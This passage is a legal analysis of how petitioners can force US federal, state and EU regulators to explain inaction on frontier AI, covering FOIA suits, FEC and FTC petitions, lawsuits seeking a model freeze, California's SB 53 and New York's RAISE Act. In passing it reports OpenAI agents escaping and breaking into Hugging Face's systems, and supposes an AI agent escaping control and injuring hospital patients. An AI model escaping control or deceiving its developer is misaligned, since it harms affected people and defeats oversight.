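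This exception does not by itself prevent judicial review, and companies have got judges to examine military decisions about AI. After Anthropic sought limits on how the Pentagon could use its models, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Anthropic could make the government defend its actions in both cases, but someone who thinks the government has been too lenient with the company has no comparable case to bring.

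### The suit for the framework

Protect Democracy, the advocacy group that also represented the former FCC officials, has instead asked for documents. On 7 August 2026 it sent Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the text of the voluntary framework, the names of its participants and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government launched in July to coordinate with AI companies on repairing software flaws.

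FOIA is section 552 of the APA, and the export control statute leaves it in place. BIS must therefore respond to document requests, even though it need not answer a petition for a new control. FOIA also covers some, but not all, offices close to the President. The Office of the National Cyber Director accepts requests for its own records but not for those of the White House Office, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page.

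The group asked for quick answers to its FOIA requests but did not get them. The cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. BIS and the Treasury did not respond to the request for expedited processing within the ten days FOIA allows, and the science office asked the group to resubmit its request by other means.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of records by the end of the month. It argued that a later victory would be much less useful because new models were already going through the framework and California's legislature was voting on AI standards without having seen the framework. Two weeks later, the group narrowed its request to four categories of records.

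On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the accompanying index, a list of withheld documents with the reason for each. The government had found 30 records, with 60 pages in total:

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
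| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

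As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds. The government's case looks strongest for the 28 messages. The government says it took the names from customer lists the companies had submitted in confidence, and businesses normally keep such lists private.

The government's case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified under the executive order on classified documents, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) restated in another case. In August an official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The government can classify a document after somebody requests it, but only if a senior official directs this for that particular document. The exemption for internal deliberations is also doubtful, because it protects discussions that lead to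 a decision, not the policy that officials adopt. Protect Democracy alleges that the government has already shared the framework with selected companies, which would make it harder to call the document internal.

The group's most interesting request was for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government identified only the draft executive order in response. This may be reasonable, since officials hardly need a statute to accept voluntary help from companies. But the response gives a petitioner no sign that the government has found an overlooked regulatory power in an older law.

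### Documents and reasons

FOIA is much easier to use than the law on agency inaction. Anyone can request records without showing an interest in them, and a refusal is enough to give the requester standing to sue. In court, the agency has the burden of justifying each refusal, and the judge reviews it de novo and can read the disputed pages in private. Someone who challenges the denial of a rulemaking petition has to prove an injury and then faces a very deferential standard.

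But FOIA applies only to records that already exist. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court explained that FOIA does not require agencies to write opinions they would not otherwise have to write. If the NSA decided that a model was below the threshold and nobody recorded why, a request would not reveal the reason. If an analyst wrote a memorandum recommending that decision, the agency could probably withhold it as classified or deliberative.

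Under section 555(e), an agency that denies a petition has to write an explanation, even if its officials had never thought about the subject before. A court that finds the explanation inadequate can send the matter back to the agency. In a FOIA case, by contrast, a judge can order the agency to release a document that shows terrible reasoning but cannot order it to reconsider.

A petitioner can use both. Flyers Rights asked the FAA for the studies behind its denial, and won a remand partly because those studies did not address seat dimensions. If Protect Democracy obtains the framework, someone could use it in the same way, for example to show the CPSC that the government's tests do not cover the injuries described in a petition. But the framework would not give any agency the power to make the rule.

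## What have federal agencies done when asked to act on AI?

Advocacy groups have been asking federal agencies to act on AI since at least 2020. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and a research organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), both asked the FTC to act, as did a private citizen, Andrew Gonzalez. Public Citizen asked the FEC, which administers campaign finance law, and received the fullest answer.

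| Filed | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2020 | EPIC asks the FTC for a rule on businesses' use of AI | EPIC's case page lists none |
| 30 March 2023 | CAIDP asks the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt new releases of GPT models | No acknowledgement by 10 July 2023, then press reports of an investigation |
| By June 2023 | Public Citizen asks the FEC for a rule or guidance on deepfakes | Deadlock on 22 June 2023 |
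| 13 July 2023 | Public Citizen asks the FEC again | Refusal after 14 months |
| 28 November 2025 | Gonzalez asks the FTC to make businesses disclose AI pricing | The FTC invites comments after eight weeks |

### Deepfakes in campaign ads

Federal law forbids candidates to "fraudulently misrepresent" themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate on a matter that damages the other candidate. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to specify that this ban covers deliberately deceptive deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-generated images, audio or video.

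The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has six commissioners and needs four votes to act. On 22 June 2023, they split three to three on whether to publish the petition and invite comments for 60 days. The meeting lasted ten minutes, according to the FEC's *Minutes of an Open Meeting* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators’ Scrutiny* reports that Allen Dickerson, who voted against publication, thought the FEC lacked jurisdiction and said the petitioning group "should take this up with Congress".

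A deadlock may leave a petitioner with no decision for a court to review. In *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016), the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review a two-to-two split at the federal energy regulator. A petitioner can still ask a court to order an answer, but only after an unreasonable delay. Public Citizen instead filed a second petition three weeks after the deadlock on its AI petition.

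Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against “Fraudulent Misrepresentation” Applies* (2023) identified the regulation it wanted to change, which opponents had complained the first petition did not do. It also answered the doubts about jurisdiction by arguing that a candidate who puts false words in an opponent's mouth is fraudulently speaking "for" that opponent. Under this reading, parodies and clearly labelled deepfakes would remain legal.

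This time the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comments and received more than 2,000. On 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, they voted not to start a rulemaking. Torchinsky and Roberts, in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, report that the vote was five to one.

The Federal Election Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) explains in only a few sentences why the agency declined to make a new rule on AI. The FEC reasoned that the statute is "technology neutral" and already applies to every means of committing "the specified fraud", including AI, so it would address particular technologies case by case. On the same day, it adopted an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law. That rule states that the statute covers this fraud whether it is committed with AI, forged signatures or altered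 documents.

### Would the refusal survive in court?

A court applying the deferential standard would probably uphold the FEC's decision. The statute does not require a rule on deepfakes, and the FEC's own regulations list "the desirability of proceeding on a case-by-case basis" among the factors it may consider. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar preference from the FDA in *Compassion Over Killing*.

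The main weakness of the FEC's decision is that it did not answer Public Citizen's central question of whether a candidate who fabricates an opponent's words is misrepresenting who is speaking. The FEC said the law covers AI versions of "the specified fraud" but not whether a deepfake of an opponent is that kind of fraud. A demanding judge might send the decision back for an answer.

FEC chairman Sean Cooksey did address the question in a separate opinion, *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, arguing that such deepfakes "go well beyond the statute's terms". In his view, the law forbids candidates to disguise the source of a message, and an ad that invents an opponent's statements is generally legal if a proper disclaimer identifies who made it. He cited a Republican campaign in California that attacked its Democratic opponent in a letter on the letterhead of the Orange County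 Democrats, with the real sender disclosed only in tiny print on the back flap of the envelope.

Cooksey's reading fits the text better when a television ad names its sponsor. It is less convincing when a phone call uses an opponent's cloned voice and names no sponsor, because the caller is pretending to be the opponent. Public Citizen's argument therefore works for some deepfakes, and the FEC could have specified which ones.

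Under *Chenery*, a court would judge the FEC on its published notice, not on what Cooksey wrote for himself alone. If the FEC had adopted his view that it lacked authority, a court would have decided that question de novo. The FEC left the question open, which made its refusal easier to defend but gave candidates less guidance.

Cooksey also argued that the FEC had no technical expertise, that campaigns had used AI so little that deciding case by case was better, and that a rule could restrict free speech. He considered each of these enough to reject the petition. He added that technology companies were already taking voluntary steps. The point about expertise is weak, since agencies invite comments partly to learn what they do not know. The point about limited use was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on facts that can change with every election. Anyone filing a new petition with evidence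 from later campaigns could argue, as the horse protection group did, that the old reason no longer holds.

His reliance on voluntary steps resembles one of the arguments EPA lost in 2007. That argument would be safer for the FEC, which has no statutory duty like EPA's to judge whether something is dangerous.

### A rule or an investigation

The two advocacy groups that went to the FTC asked for different things. EPIC's *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce* requested a rule under the FTC's power to define unfair or deceptive practices. Its main example was HireVue, which had more than 700 corporate customers and used AI to score job candidates, largely on their voice and appearance. Candidates could not see how the system scored them.

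To show that unfair uses of AI were "prevalent", as the FTC's statute requires, EPIC cited an estimate that 37% of businesses used some form of AI. The estimate did not measure how common unfair uses were, so the FTC could reasonably have denied the petition for lack of evidence. EPIC's case page lists neither a denial nor a lawsuit. If the FTC still has not replied, the petition has been pending for six years and ten months.

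When the FTC changed its petition rules in September 2021, it described a previous practice under which it had "no obligation to respond" to petitions (announcement reproduced in CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI*, 2023). That practice is hard to reconcile with section 555(b) of the APA. EPIC could ask a court to order an answer to its petition, but it would need standing, perhaps through a member who was rejected for a job by hiring software and might be assessed by it again. The FTC could point out that it sought public comment in 2022 on possible commercial surveillance rules, and that this covered some of the same issues as the petition. EPIC (2022) submitted more than 200 pages of comments.

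CAIDP instead asked for enforcement against one company. In a 46-page complaint, it urged the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4, then the company's leading model, until safeguards were in place. In May 2023 Christabel Randolph of CAIDP told the commissioners at a public meeting that the FTC had not acknowledged the complaint. She asked them to explain why if they did not intend to investigate.

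The FTC had no legal duty to explain. Under *Chaney*, a court would almost certainly have dismissed a suit over its silence or a refusal, because no statute tells the FTC when it must investigate a company. Ten days before filing its complaint, CAIDP had announced that it would also petition for a rule on generative AI, but CAIDP's published chronology lists only the complaint. A petition would have given CAIDP a right to an answer and a chance of judicial review.

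CAIDP's complaint seems to have achieved more than EPIC's petition. Shortly after CAIDP sent the FTC more evidence in July 2023, newspapers reported that the agency was investigating OpenAI. The FTC's questions covered bias, privacy, safety and deception, as the complaint had. CAIDP presents the investigation as a response to its complaint, which is plausible, although ChatGPT was already attracting regulators' attention in several countries. In November 2023 the group was still urging the FTC to finish the investigation and order safeguards. If the FTC had decided to stop investigating, CAIDP could not have challenged that decision in court.

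### The FTC since 2025

Gonzalez, an individual with no organisation behind him, filed *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Deceptive Pricing Architecture and Algorithmic Market Manipulation* (2025) under the new petition rules. He asked the FTC to make businesses disclose when they use AI to set prices, decide who is eligible for a service or sort products. The FTC opened a public docket within two months, published the request for comment and received eight comments (Federal Register, 2026), but it set no date for a decision.

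Gonzalez's chances of getting a rule look poor. Four days after the notice appeared, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking plans, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). The remark, made at a conference, was not a denial of his petition, so he could not challenge it in court. If the FTC does reject the petition, it will have to give a better reason than that.

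The FTC has been more willing to investigate. In September 2026 it confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The following month, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about recent safety incidents. The FTC could cite these investigations as a reason to postpone a rule, and a court would probably accept that.

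None of these five requests was a rulemaking petition about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. CAIDP's complaint came closest, because it cited risks to public safety and sought to halt the release of a leading model. But it asked for action against a single company. These files therefore contain no example of an agency explaining why it will not make a rule on catastrophic risk.

### Suing the companies instead

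On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The lawsuit does not depend on any regulator. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) says the groups want to stop more capable systems, and also to bar AI systems from autonomously researching such systems.

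The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- using AI systems to build better ones, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence in general
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
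- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The groups also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole public shares.

Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state alleges that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety and developed models that could endanger the public (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). Florida had sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's request. OpenAI has attributed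 the pause to a research model gaining internet access, and the timing does not show that Florida's request caused it.

These plaintiffs may find it easier to establish standing than someone challenging a federal agency. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that kind of injury in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, but Article III does not bind state courts. California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a group can meet this test by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. The attorney general does not have to show this loss.

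If the plaintiffs win, a judge can order a company to change what it does, whereas a successful challenge to a denied petition usually produces only a new decision from the agency. Even before a ruling, plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. California can also seek civil penalties. These suits don't require any federal agency to have power over AI, and the judge doesn't have to defer to developers as courts do to agencies.

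But the plaintiffs have to prove that a company broke the law, and a freeze on frontier AI is an extraordinary thing to ask of one trial judge. California courts sometimes decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, for much the same reason Rehnquist gave for leaving enforcement priorities to agencies. Bonta's claim about deceptive statements is more conventional and has a better chance than the request for a freeze, since a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew.

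A petitioner does not have to prove wrongdoing, and filing costs little. A rule can also cover every developer within the agency's jurisdiction, including companies that do not exist yet, while an injunction generally binds only the companies in the case. The agency must take public comment before it adopts a binding rule, and it must give reasons if it denies the petition, whereas developers do not owe the public a similar explanation for releasing a model.

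Petitions and lawsuits can support each other. The companies will probably argue that decisions about frontier AI belong to regulators, and an FTC letter denying a petition for lack of authority would help the plaintiffs answer that argument. Evidence from the lawsuits could strengthen a petition, unless the court keeps it confidential. For example, sworn testimony about how OpenAI's agents escaped could help Hugging Face show which safeguard would have stopped them.

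## Could state AI regulators be made to explain themselves?

Congress has not put any federal agency in charge of frontier AI. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

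The federal APA does not cover state agencies, so neither *Chaney* nor *Massachusetts v. EPA* determines whether a state court can review their inaction. Each state has its own rules on petitions, deadlines and standing, and someone who could not sue in federal court may be able to sue in state court. California requires its agencies to answer petitions quickly but has given its AI regulators very little power to make rules. New York's AI office has much more power to make rules, but residents have weaker means of making it respond.

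### Who does what under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

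Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can report incidents too. The Department of Technology advises the Legislature on whether the law's main definitions are out of date. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

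| Task | Body | Wording | Type of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's | Emergency Services | "may adopt regulations" | Rulemaking, optional |
| Revoke that acceptance if the standard no longer qualifies | Emergency Services | "shall revoke" | Rulemaking, mandatory |
| Review incident reports | Emergency Services | "shall" for developers' reports, "may" for the public's | Neither rulemaking nor enforcement |
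| Recommend changes to definitions by 1 January 2027, then yearly | Department of Technology | "shall" | Advice to the Legislature |
| Sue for penalties | Attorney general | "only by the Attorney General" | Enforcement |

The first two rows contain the only express rulemaking power over developers in SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services can let a developer report incidents under a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The office has no express power to tell developers how to test or contain their models.

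It also cannot change what counts as a critical safety incident. If AI agents broke into a company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, without injuring anyone or causing a billion dollars of damage, the incident would count only if a model had deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not this one. A resident who thinks this definition is too narrow has to persuade the Legislature to change it.

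### California's 30-day deadline

Under section 11340.6 of the California Government Code, "any interested person" may petition a state agency to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation. The petition must describe the regulation, give a reason for it and cite the agency's authority to make it, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*.

Section 11340.7, also reproduced by FindLaw, then gives the agency 30 days either to schedule a public hearing or to deny the petition in writing and explain its decision "on the merits". The agency must also send its decision, with reasons, for publication in the California Regulatory Notice Register, the state's official journal of rulemaking. Any interested person can ask for reconsideration within 60 days, and the agency has another 30 days to respond.

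These duties are much firmer than the federal ones, under which McKinney, the injured veteran, waited eight years for an answer. California agencies treat the deadline as routine. The state's prisons department (CDCR) tells staff in its *Operations Manual* that it must formally respond within 30 days. When the state's public health department (CDPH) denied a petition about reports of adverse events, it went through the proposed regulation part by part. It called a proposed schedule for keeping records unnecessary because the department already followed schedules posted on the Secretary of State's website.

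If an agency misses the deadline or gives poor reasons, the petitioner can ask a California court for a writ of mandate, the state's form of mandamus. Section 1085 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a court compel an act that the law specifically requires. Answering a petition within 30 days is such an act, so a petitioner should not have to argue that the delay was unreasonable, as they would in a *TRAC* case. Once the agency has answered, review is deferential: courts generally ask whether a decision about rulemaking was arbitrary, lacked any evidentiary support or broke the required procedure, and they do not tell an agency how to use its discretion.

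Standing is easier to establish in California courts than in federal court. A petitioner normally needs a "beneficial interest", meaning a special interest beyond the public's, but the courts can waive this requirement when someone seeks to enforce a public duty. In *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011), the California Supreme Court let a group that included plastic bag makers sue on that basis over a city's failure to prepare a full environmental report. A judge may refuse the waiver where other public interests weigh against it, so a petitioner who has been injured should still mention the injury.

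### A refusal in California

Suppose that in February 2027 an AI agent escapes its developer's control and disrupts a hospital in Fresno, injuring several patients. The developer reports the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts the report from the state's public records law, so a resident learns of the incident from a newspaper.

On 1 March the resident petitions the office for a rule requiring developers to publish an account of how each such incident happened. The office has until 31 March to respond, and on that day it denies the petition, explaining that SB 53 does not authorise it to demand public accounts. The resident has until 30 May to ask for reconsideration, and can then seek a writ of mandate. California sets no short deadline for this kind of writ. Courts usually apply a general limit of three or four years, although they can reject a claim after an unreasonable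 delay.

The office would probably win. A California court decides for itself what a statute means, though it gives some weight to the agency's view. The text also supports the office. The resident could argue that the office's duty to "establish a mechanism" for incident reports implies a power to set further requirements. But SB 53 already specifies the four things a report must include, and the Legislature made those reports confidential. A rule forcing developers to publish much the same information would be hard to reconcile with those provisions.

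The resident would still have received a public explanation within a month. If the office had said only that the rule was "unnecessary", without discussing the incident, a court might well have ordered it to reconsider, because section 11340.7 requires reasons on the merits.

If the resident had asked the attorney general to seek a penalty from the developer, the petition statute would not have applied, and a court would almost certainly have refused to intervene. In *Dix v. Superior Court* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that neither a crime victim nor any other citizen has a legally enforceable interest in how the state prosecutes someone else. SB 53's penalties are civil, but courts would very likely defer to the attorney general's choices in the same way. Nobody could have forced the attorney general to sue OpenAI in November, though the suit shows some willingness to act against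 developers.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of a critical safety incident, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than SB 53's 15 days.

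New York also created a dedicated regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed" under section 1429 of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, including for "post-critical safety incident information". California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

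Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, which is fair for its power over disclosure, but its enforcement powers are narrower. The office can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in it. The attorney general brings the larger cases, such as those over unreported incidents or misleading statements about risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for this work on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

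The office, known as DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. EconoTimes describes these preparations without mentioning any proposed rules. When the office got its first full-time employee in September, the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office would have trouble imposing a kill switch under section 1429, which concerns implementing a disclosure law. Such a requirement would also be open to the objection that succeeded in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), where New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature.

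### Challenging a refusal in New York

New Yorkers challenge state agencies through an Article 78 proceeding, a single procedure that replaced several older writs and is named after part of the state's civil procedure law. A court can order an agency to perform a duty that the law imposes on it, and can set aside a decision that was arbitrary and capricious, violated the required procedure or rested on a legal error. A petitioner normally has only four months to file, starting when the decision becomes final or when the agency refuses a demand that it perform its duty.

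New York's State Administrative Procedure Act governs how agencies propose and adopt rules, but it appears to give the public no general right to petition for a rule. It does let people ask for a declaratory ruling on how an existing rule or statute applies to particular facts. The RAISE Act doesn't provide that right either. Anyone can write to the office and suggest a rule, but the Act does not require a reply.

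Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is in Buffalo, and on 1 March 2027 a resident asks the New York office for the same rule. The office could not credibly answer that it lacks the power, since the Act mentions information about past incidents. It might write back on 1 June that it is new and wants to study a year of reports before adding requirements. The resident would have until 1 October to start an Article 78 proceeding.

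Standing would be harder to establish in New York than in California. In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. County of Suffolk* (1991), New York's highest court required a plaintiff in a land use case to show harm different from that of the public at large, and courts have applied the requirement in other fields. A patient whose treatment the attack interrupted could probably meet it, but a resident who had only read about the attack probably could not.

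A court would then very likely uphold the refusal. The Act lets the office decide whether rules are "needed" and whether further reporting would help, and a new regulator with few staff could rationally wait for evidence. The resident's chances would be better if the office had wrongly denied having the power, or had given no reason. New York courts follow much the same rule as *Chenery*, so the office's lawyers could not supply a better reason later.

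If the office never replied, the resident would have a weak case unless a law required an answer, as California's petition statute and section 555(b) of the federal APA do. A cautious New York official might therefore prefer not to reply, because a letter would give a court something to review.

The resident could not avoid this problem by demanding enforcement. The RAISE Act says the attorney general "may" sue, and expressly gives private people no right to sue over violations. New York courts have been unwilling to order enforcement even where officials seemed to be ignoring a law. In *Alliance to End Chickens as Kaporos v. New York City Police Department* (2018), opponents of a Brooklyn religious ritual in which participants kill chickens asked the courts to make the city enforce its health and animal cruelty laws. The state's highest court refused because enforcing those laws involved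 discretion.

### Could federal law override the state laws?

Both routes depend on the state statutes surviving federal pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of 29 November 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws, and the main attempts to override them had come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

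President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can pressure states but cannot cancel their laws, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

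In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. The FTC's theory also looks weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require developers to disclose risks and report incidents. No federal scheme for frontier AI requires the opposite. Courts have not tested the theory in Colorado, which replaced its law in May before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

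Congress is the more serious threat. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. New York's office might make rules on almost exactly these subjects.

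Much would depend on whether "new" covered regulations issued under an existing statute. If it did, the RAISE Act could remain in force while the office lost the power to issue more regulations under it. The office could then deny the Buffalo resident's request on the ground that federal law forbade the rule, and a court would probably agree. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, so residents could still use Article 78 and writs of mandate, but they could ask for much less.

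On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach, floor pre-emption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January, and the bill's sponsors are rewriting it to protect stronger state rules, Broadband Breakfast reports. New York could then still require developers to publish accounts of incidents, though someone would have to decide whether that made its law "more protective".

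A federal reporting law would also let California's Office of Emergency Services use its narrow rulemaking power. The office could accept the federal standard in place of the state's, and residents could petition for or against that choice. If Congress or a federal agency later weakened the standard so that it no longer qualified, the office would have to revoke its acceptance. Because SB 53 uses "shall" for this duty, a resident could ask a court to order the revocation itself, not just an explanation.

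## Can EU institutions be made to explain inaction on AI?

Developers that offer frontier models in Europe are also subject to the EU's AI Act. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them. No US federal agency has comparable powers over frontier AI. But someone who thinks the AI Office is doing too little has few ways to make it explain why, and hardly any that lead to a court.

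### The action for failure to act

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a claimant ask the EU courts to declare that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the claimant must first call on the institution to act. The institution then has two months to define its position. If it does not, the claimant has two more months to sue.

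The European Parliament used this procedure against the Council, which represents national governments, over the lack of a common transport policy. It called on the Council to act on 21 September 1982, received a reply on 22 November and sued on 22 January 1983, according to an official opinion in the case reproduced by the Dutch publisher Sdu. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), let the case proceed because the Council's reply had neither admitted nor denied the failure to act. In 1985 it ruled partly in the Parliament's favour.

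A clearer reply, even a refusal, would normally have ended the action because the institution would no longer have been silent. A late reply can have the same effect. In *Pesqueras Echebastar SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), a dispute over aid for building a fishing vessel, the CJEU held that a company could not sue once the Commission had replied, even though the two months had passed. If an institution adopts the requested measure after the claimant sues but before judgment, the court no longer needs to rule, according to a case summary on Lexploria, a legal research service.

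Article 265 does not turn silence into a refusal, as Eliantonio (2020) points out in *Silence of the EU Authorities*. A claimant who wins gets a declaration, and the institution must then comply with the judgment, but where it has discretion it may do so by refusing the request. The claimant can then ask the courts to annul the refusal under Article 263, again within two months, but only if it is a decision that this claimant is entitled to challenge.

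### Who may sue

Member states and the main EU institutions can sue without showing a personal stake. A private claimant must show that the institution failed to address a measure to them, or failed to adopt one that would have concerned them directly and individually.

The CJEU set the test for individual concern in *Plaumann* (1963). A measure must affect the claimant because of some quality or circumstance that sets them apart from everyone else. The claimant in *Plaumann*, an importer of clementines, lost because anyone could have gone into the same trade. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries, including Kenya and Fiji, argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. The CJEU held that they could not sue because, although climate change might affect each family differently, that did not set any of them apart in the way *Plaumann* requires.

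Someone who sued because they feared an AI catastrophe would fail for the same reason. Under the EU test, a danger that threatens everyone may leave no private person able to sue, whereas US courts accept that many people can share a concrete injury. An advocacy group usually cannot sue either unless its members could have sued on their own.

Claimants do better when a law gives them a role in the procedure. Under the treaty on nuclear energy, anyone concerned by certain decisions about uranium supplies can refer the matter to the Commission, which has one month to decide. They can sue if the Commission takes no decision, according to Lexploria's summary of a case on this rule. In a government subsidy case, also on Lexploria, the court accepted that competitors could sue over the Commission's failure to open a formal investigation because the rules treated them as interested parties. Whether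 anyone can challenge the AI Office's inaction therefore depends largely on what role the AI Act gives complainants.

### What other complainants receive

People who complain to the Commission that a member state is breaking EU law have no enforceable right to an answer. In *Star Fruit* (1989), a Belgian banana trader wanted the Commission to take France to court over its import rules. The CJEU held that the Commission has discretion over whether to bring such cases, and that a private company cannot require it to. A private party cannot challenge an express refusal either, as a 1995 ruling (available on BAILII) confirms. This is stricter than the US presumption against reviewing non-enforcement decisions, which a plaintiff can sometimes overcome. The same EU rule would apply to a citizen who complained that a government had never set up its AI regulator.

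Competition complainants have much stronger rights. Automec, an Italian car dealer, complained that BMW had stopped supplying it, and the Commission declined to pursue the complaint, partly because Italian courts were already hearing the dispute. In *Automec II* (1992), the EU's lower court held that the Commission may set priorities and need not investigate every complaint. But it must consider each complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it, and judges will check those reasons for legal errors and obvious misjudgements. Automec lost because the Commission's reasons were adequate.

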